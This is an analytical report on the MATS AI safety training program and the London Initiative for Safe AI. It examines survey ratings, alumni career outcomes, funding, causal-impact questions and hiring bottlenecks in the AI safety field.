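Mentors assessed 56 of the 63 winter scholars halfway through the program. They thought 43 of the 56 (77%) could be first author of a paper at a top conference within a year, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab, and 9 (16%) could found a safety research organisation. The question was what a scholar could probably achieve "if they wanted to", so mentors were judging ability rather than predicting what the cohort would do.

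### How much the ratings prove

None of these surveys had a control group. MATS rejects 85% of its applicants, so it starts with able people, some of whom could have written a conference paper or gotten a lab job without it. In an optional summer survey, all 17 respondents said they would have spent the time less usefully without MATS, but those who answered may have been the most satisfied. A better test would compare, over time, applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one.

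Self-ratings can also change without any change in skill. A scholar who meets experts may realise how little they knew, and rate themselves lower even after learning a great deal. Someone who has just given up ten weeks has a reason to believe the time was well spent. In summer, two scholars' ratings for breadth fell by a point. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the two scholars had become more realistic or were answering inconsistently. A former scholar replied that the fall might be genuine, because MATS had made them concentrate on a few topics and read less widely.

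Mentors were rating scholars they had chosen and trained, and they generally rated them more highly than the scholars rated themselves. After the summer program, Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors rated their support for continuing the research at 7 or more out of 10 for 94% of scholars. A reader, Vaniver, pointed out that people often treat 7 as a neutral score, so the result might mean only that 6% had failed. MATS replied that 46% had received a 9 or 10. A mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about. One reader still felt that the summary was an attempt to "oversell" the program and would have preferred plain averages.

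The exchange led MATS to correct its graph, which it found had left out some of the top scores, and to add mentors' ratings of individual skills, which it had omitted to save space. The average rating for continued support was 8.1 in both summer and winter, but the two results are not comparable. In summer, a 5 meant that the mentor was undecided about whether the work should continue, while in winter it meant a moderate preference that the scholar carry on.

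In a dispute under the winter report about scholars' motives, MATS cited mentors' ratings as evidence that most scholars sincerely wanted to reduce AI risk. A reader objected that many of those mentors worked at, or closely with, the leading AI companies, and so had made the career choice that worried critics. MATS replied that mentors at those companies had given their scholars lower ratings, averaging 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. MATS thought these mentors were probably stricter and their scholars probably less committed. The ratings don't show how much each explanation contributed, because each scholar was rated only by their own mentor.

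One commenter on the summer report suspected that a few scholars account for most of the program's impact. If so, these averages could be a poor measure of a cohort's effect, because one scholar could change the field even if the cohort's ratings were mediocre. The commenter also said a donor would care more about research and careers than satisfaction scores. A MATS representative who worked on the report found the suspicion plausible. The representative said the team had left careers for a later study because they take 3 to 12 months to assess, and that MATS expected to achieve more by training researchers than through the papers they wrote during the program. Smith is named on the report, but this reply should not be attributed to him.

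### Support and ratings since 2024

Research management has become a profession within MATS, and by December 2025, according to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), senior managers were leading sub-teams. The job has also moved closer to the research. MATS's *Research Manager* describes staff who talk to mentors as well as fellows, comment on papers, and sometimes join a research team in a supporting role.

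According to the London manager, mentors and fellows meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only research, while the manager helps with "literally everything else", from job applications to sleep. A fellow's experience therefore depends heavily on the manager as well as the mentor. Mentors don't necessarily give less time than they did in 2024, since the earlier figure of two hours covered all communication, not just meetings.

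Kidd wrote while raising money for 2026 that participants had given the most recent program an overall rating of 9.4 out of 10. He did not say how the question was worded or how many people answered it, so the apparent rise from 9.2 means little.

The London manager is more critical, despite calling MATS "hard to beat" as an employer. The manager thinks most or all staff fall short of MATS's four stated values, which include transparent reasoning and a focus on impact, because they have too little incentive to follow them. The essay, one of 30 the manager set out to write in a single day, leaves out the details. The manager put those in an internal memo to MATS, along with proposals for changes the manager considers necessary.

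## What happens to researchers after the program

A fellow who leaves MATS with a paper and a good reference still needs somewhere to work. In 2024, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced LISA, which had opened the previous September, and argued that there were too few places like it. They list Smith as one of LISA's six team members. According to the announcement, all six, along with five advisers, believed in LISA's mission and helped with the post.

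### More graduates than posts

Fox and colleagues thought the critical bottleneck came after capable people had finished their training. Many strong scholars could not find a post in AI safety after MATS or a relevant PhD, because existing organisations and universities had few openings. One former scholar told MATS in a 2024 survey that they had been applying for suitable positions "for years now" and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

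Researchers without a post could get a grant and work alone, but Fox and colleagues thought solitary researchers got less done, partly because nobody challenged their ideas. Starting an organisation meant finding co-founders and setting up a legal entity to receive money. Ordinary shared offices were a poor substitute for an institution because researchers could not discuss sensitive work freely there, and nobody nearby could fix a software problem or quickly critique an idea.

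### What LISA offered

LISA's first remedy was an office with meals, meeting rooms and desks available day and night. Long-term residents paid according to their circumstances. The office housed the safety lab Apollo Research, the course provider BlueDot Impact and training programs such as ARENA and the MATS extension, so a newcomer could meet collaborators and possible employers. Residents could also hear speakers whom a group of two or three would struggle to attract.

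LISA also helped with visas and accommodation. It planned to act as the legal employer of groups' staff and to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organization holds grants for a new group that has no legal structure of its own. MATS had relied on BERI for this sponsorship.

The most ambitious plan was for annual research fellowships. Fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks for criticism and advice, and report on their progress every three months. This would have given independent researchers an income and some supervision, which an office alone can't provide.

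LISA intended to admit mainly researchers with a record of good safety work or a convincing reference, and to draw on its founders' experience choosing mentors and scholars for MATS.

### Why London, and why many agendas

Fox and colleagues called London the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many researchers and engineers there would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Officials and researchers worked within half an hour of each other, and the British government had just hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute.

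The case for London has since become stronger. Anthropic has about 200 staff there and has taken a building with room for around 800, according to CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic for 158,000 square foot London HQ*. OpenAI will open an office there in 2027 with room for 544, more than double its current London staff (White, 2026, *OpenAI to open permanent London office next year*). Many of those jobs will be commercial, so the expansion is better evidence of a large talent pool than of new safety jobs.

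Fox and colleagues wanted LISA to house many kinds of research because they considered AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not agreed on a basic framework. The most useful agenda might not exist yet. LISA would therefore back projects that were unlikely to fail for the same reason, much as MATS does with its portfolio of mentors. They wrote that some of LISA's ideas ought to fail if it was diversifying enough. But poor selection also produces failures, so a failed project alone doesn't show that LISA is diversifying well. LISA promised regular reviews of residents' impact, which could help to distinguish failures due to diversification from those due to poor selection.

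### Would the best people come, and would anyone need it?

If a few exceptional researchers account for most of the progress, AI companies might hire them all. Fox and colleagues replied that a resident who got a safety job in industry was a success for LISA. They added that the best researchers also had good offers outside safety and so needed an attractive place to work, and that companies were not pursuing many of the agendas LISA wanted to support.

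The last reply is the strongest, because a company's hiring doesn't advance research that the company has chosen not to do. Anyone who gives the first reply concedes part of the objection. If the best residents keep leaving for industry, the neglected agendas lose the people most likely to make them work.

Fox and colleagues also denied that the government's institute made LISA redundant, saying that the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. The division was never that clear, since Apollo worked from LISA's office and was a partner of the institute. But the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has been more an employer of LISA's researchers than a rival to LISA. Fox and colleagues already listed it among the organisations that had hired LISA residents, and it has since grown from dozens of staff to hundreds,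 according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

### What became of the plans

LISA carried out the plan for a shared office and moved to the Old Street area. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* records that LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025. Early that year, it advertised for its first chief executive. It had five full-time staff, and its individual researchers had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

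There is less evidence that LISA carried out its plans for fiscal sponsorship and research fellowships. In the advert, LISA called the co-working space its primary project and mentioned neither, though it gave the new chief executive "scope to develop new programmes". It may have offered either one informally or introduced it later. The MATS Residency, which has places in London, now does much of what the LISA fellowships were meant to do, on a larger scale.

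Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in March 2025 for general support. Three other grants, including $237,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support, bring the total to about $3.4 million. LISA wanted to give small groups financial stability, but like MATS it has relied heavily on one funder.

LISA is still active, and its events in 2026 included an evening of short talks titled *If AI safety achieves one thing before 2027, what should it be?* The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including Kidd but not Smith. It is unclear whether Smith has any current role at LISA.

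The best evidence that LISA helped MATS scholars is Henry Sleight's account of one London extension, in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Sleight wrote that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA". One scholar took a job at an organisation based in LISA's office, and several began projects with people they met there. Sleight was on LISA's advisory board, so his account is not independent, but the job and the projects are concrete results.

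### Where alumni work

MATS published its latest full study of alumni careers in 2024. It covers the first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 alumni responded (46%). Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent alignment researchers. Kidd managed and edited the study, and Smith does not appear in the acknowledgements.

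If none of the 85 or so people who did not reply worked in alignment, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news about their careers are probably more willing to fill in the survey.

The independent researchers are also hard to classify. They count towards the 78%, although some were in the position LISA's founders described, able to do research but with no organisation to do it in. When asked what would help them now, 46% of respondents chose introductions to collaborators and 39% chose job recommendations.

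A slightly different figure, 80% still in the field, now circulates online. It appears to come from the call for Summer 2026 applicants, where MATS wrote that "about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety/security". MATS did not say how many people it had traced, or whether it counted independent researchers and doctoral students. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) attributes the figure to MATS and limits it to alumni who took part before 2025. The word "still" goes beyond MATS's claim, because a count of where people work today can't show how many entered the field and later left.

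A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but is not a sound basis for updating the 78%. According to an unsigned analysis for MATS, people chose whether to take part, and successful alumni are over-represented. The analysis also gives conflicting figures for one recent group, with 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which is possible only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories.

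In the same call for applicants, MATS said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Alumni have founded organisations including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval.

### How much of this did MATS cause?

Alumni careers, like the end-of-program ratings, may reflect whom MATS admits as much as what it does for them. In the 2024 study, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program, so MATS may be crediting its program with results that come from its selection of applicants.

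Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programs. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. MATS was among the most open, and one of only two to give the response rate behind its claims.

MATS does have alumni's own estimates of its effect. Of those surveyed, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, a figure that combines two quite different degrees of confidence. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, said it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

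Kidd has described the usual alternative to MATS as applying for a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping for a mentor. Replying to Thomas-Walters, he said the program mainly aimed to get people into safety careers faster and did not try to be the deciding factor in every job. He added that Coefficient Giving had done detailed, unpublished studies of MATS's impact, and that MATS was preparing a new analysis of its own.

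When another commenter suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors were volunteers who chose their own fellows, that results took 6 to 18 months to appear, and that there might be only a few years left before AI reached human level. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal to compare applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who narrowly missed out. That would only require looking up what past applicants are doing now. If MATS mainly speeds up people's careers, those just above the cut-off should have found their first safety job sooner. The weak link between application scores and later ratings makes this comparison more useful, because it suggests the two groups started with similar prospects.

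Such a study would provide little evidence about the best applicants, who were never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people would probably have succeeded anyway. If Hobbhahn's account of Apollo is right, it is a counterexample.

A fellow who gets a job may have displaced someone equally good. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth for the field only if that did not happen. By this standard, the new organisations are probably MATS's most valuable result, since they create jobs that other people can fill.

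### Can a field grow too fast?

Critics of rapid growth complained that programs like MATS were training more people than the field could employ, that some trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and that naive newcomers would lower the standard of debate. Kidd (2023) responded to these complaints in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. He wrote on behalf of MATS, but he is the only listed author and the post does not mention Smith.

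On jobs, Kidd pointed to alumni who had founded teams and were hiring. He also counted people who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills for later. This standard is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise.

On the second complaint, Kidd argued that most scholars were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have gone into AI anyway. MATS also paid less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety, which put off people who only wanted a way into the industry. Even if a few went on to make AI more capable, Kidd thought one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers.

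Suppose 5 scholars out of 60 go into capabilities work. At the lower ratio of five to one, the other 55 are worth 275 capabilities researchers, so the benefit is 55 times the harm. But the ratio is for a "typical" capabilities researcher, and Kidd justified it by saying that most of them do unimportant things such as image generation. MATS's 2024 study names three alumni in capabilities work, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a new model. People in those jobs may have far more influence than the typical researcher Kidd had in mind. The numbers so far are small, though, and only one of the three had replied in time to be counted in the study's percentages.

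Kidd said MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn how their mentors think without simply adopting their conclusions. It mixed people from different streams in its housing and discussion groups, and several scholars had switched mentors when their interests diverged. Admission has since become much harder, so MATS has not grown by lowering its entry requirements. But tougher admission does not show that fellows think independently, and greater competition for mentors' approval could even encourage fellows to agree with them.

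A disagreement about how soon dangerous AI will arrive underlies all this. Kidd accepted that slow, careful growth would be wiser if it were far off, but MATS's leaders already thought it was fairly near. He has since gone further, complaining in *AI safety undervalues founders* that funders have held new organisations back while the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year without worrying about dilution. The comparison is not quite fair, because a company soon finds out whether its new staff can build a better model, while poor safety research can go unnoticed for years.

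### Are posts still scarce?

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. He found that organisations often had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they looked for researchers who could work alone almost at once. They trusted references from people they knew over publications or interviews. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has an interest in his conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route to jobs. Other evidence supports his finding about supervision.

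Żurek reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and also found that senior researchers are scarce. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers struggle to find research managers, senior operations staff, security specialists and people who understand both technology and government. Some general roles attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom are suitable.

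In 2024, Fox and colleagues emphasised a shortage of openings. Employers now emphasise a shortage of people to supervise new hires, so the problem has changed more than it has eased. Shared offices and fiscal sponsorship are more useful to researchers who are ready to work independently than to those who still need a supervisor, unless senior researchers in the building have time to help.

AI may make matters worse for juniors. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers got much more out of coding agents because they could tell when the code was badly designed. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the judgement to choose what to work on.

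Employers disagreed on how long fellowships should last. Some thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research.
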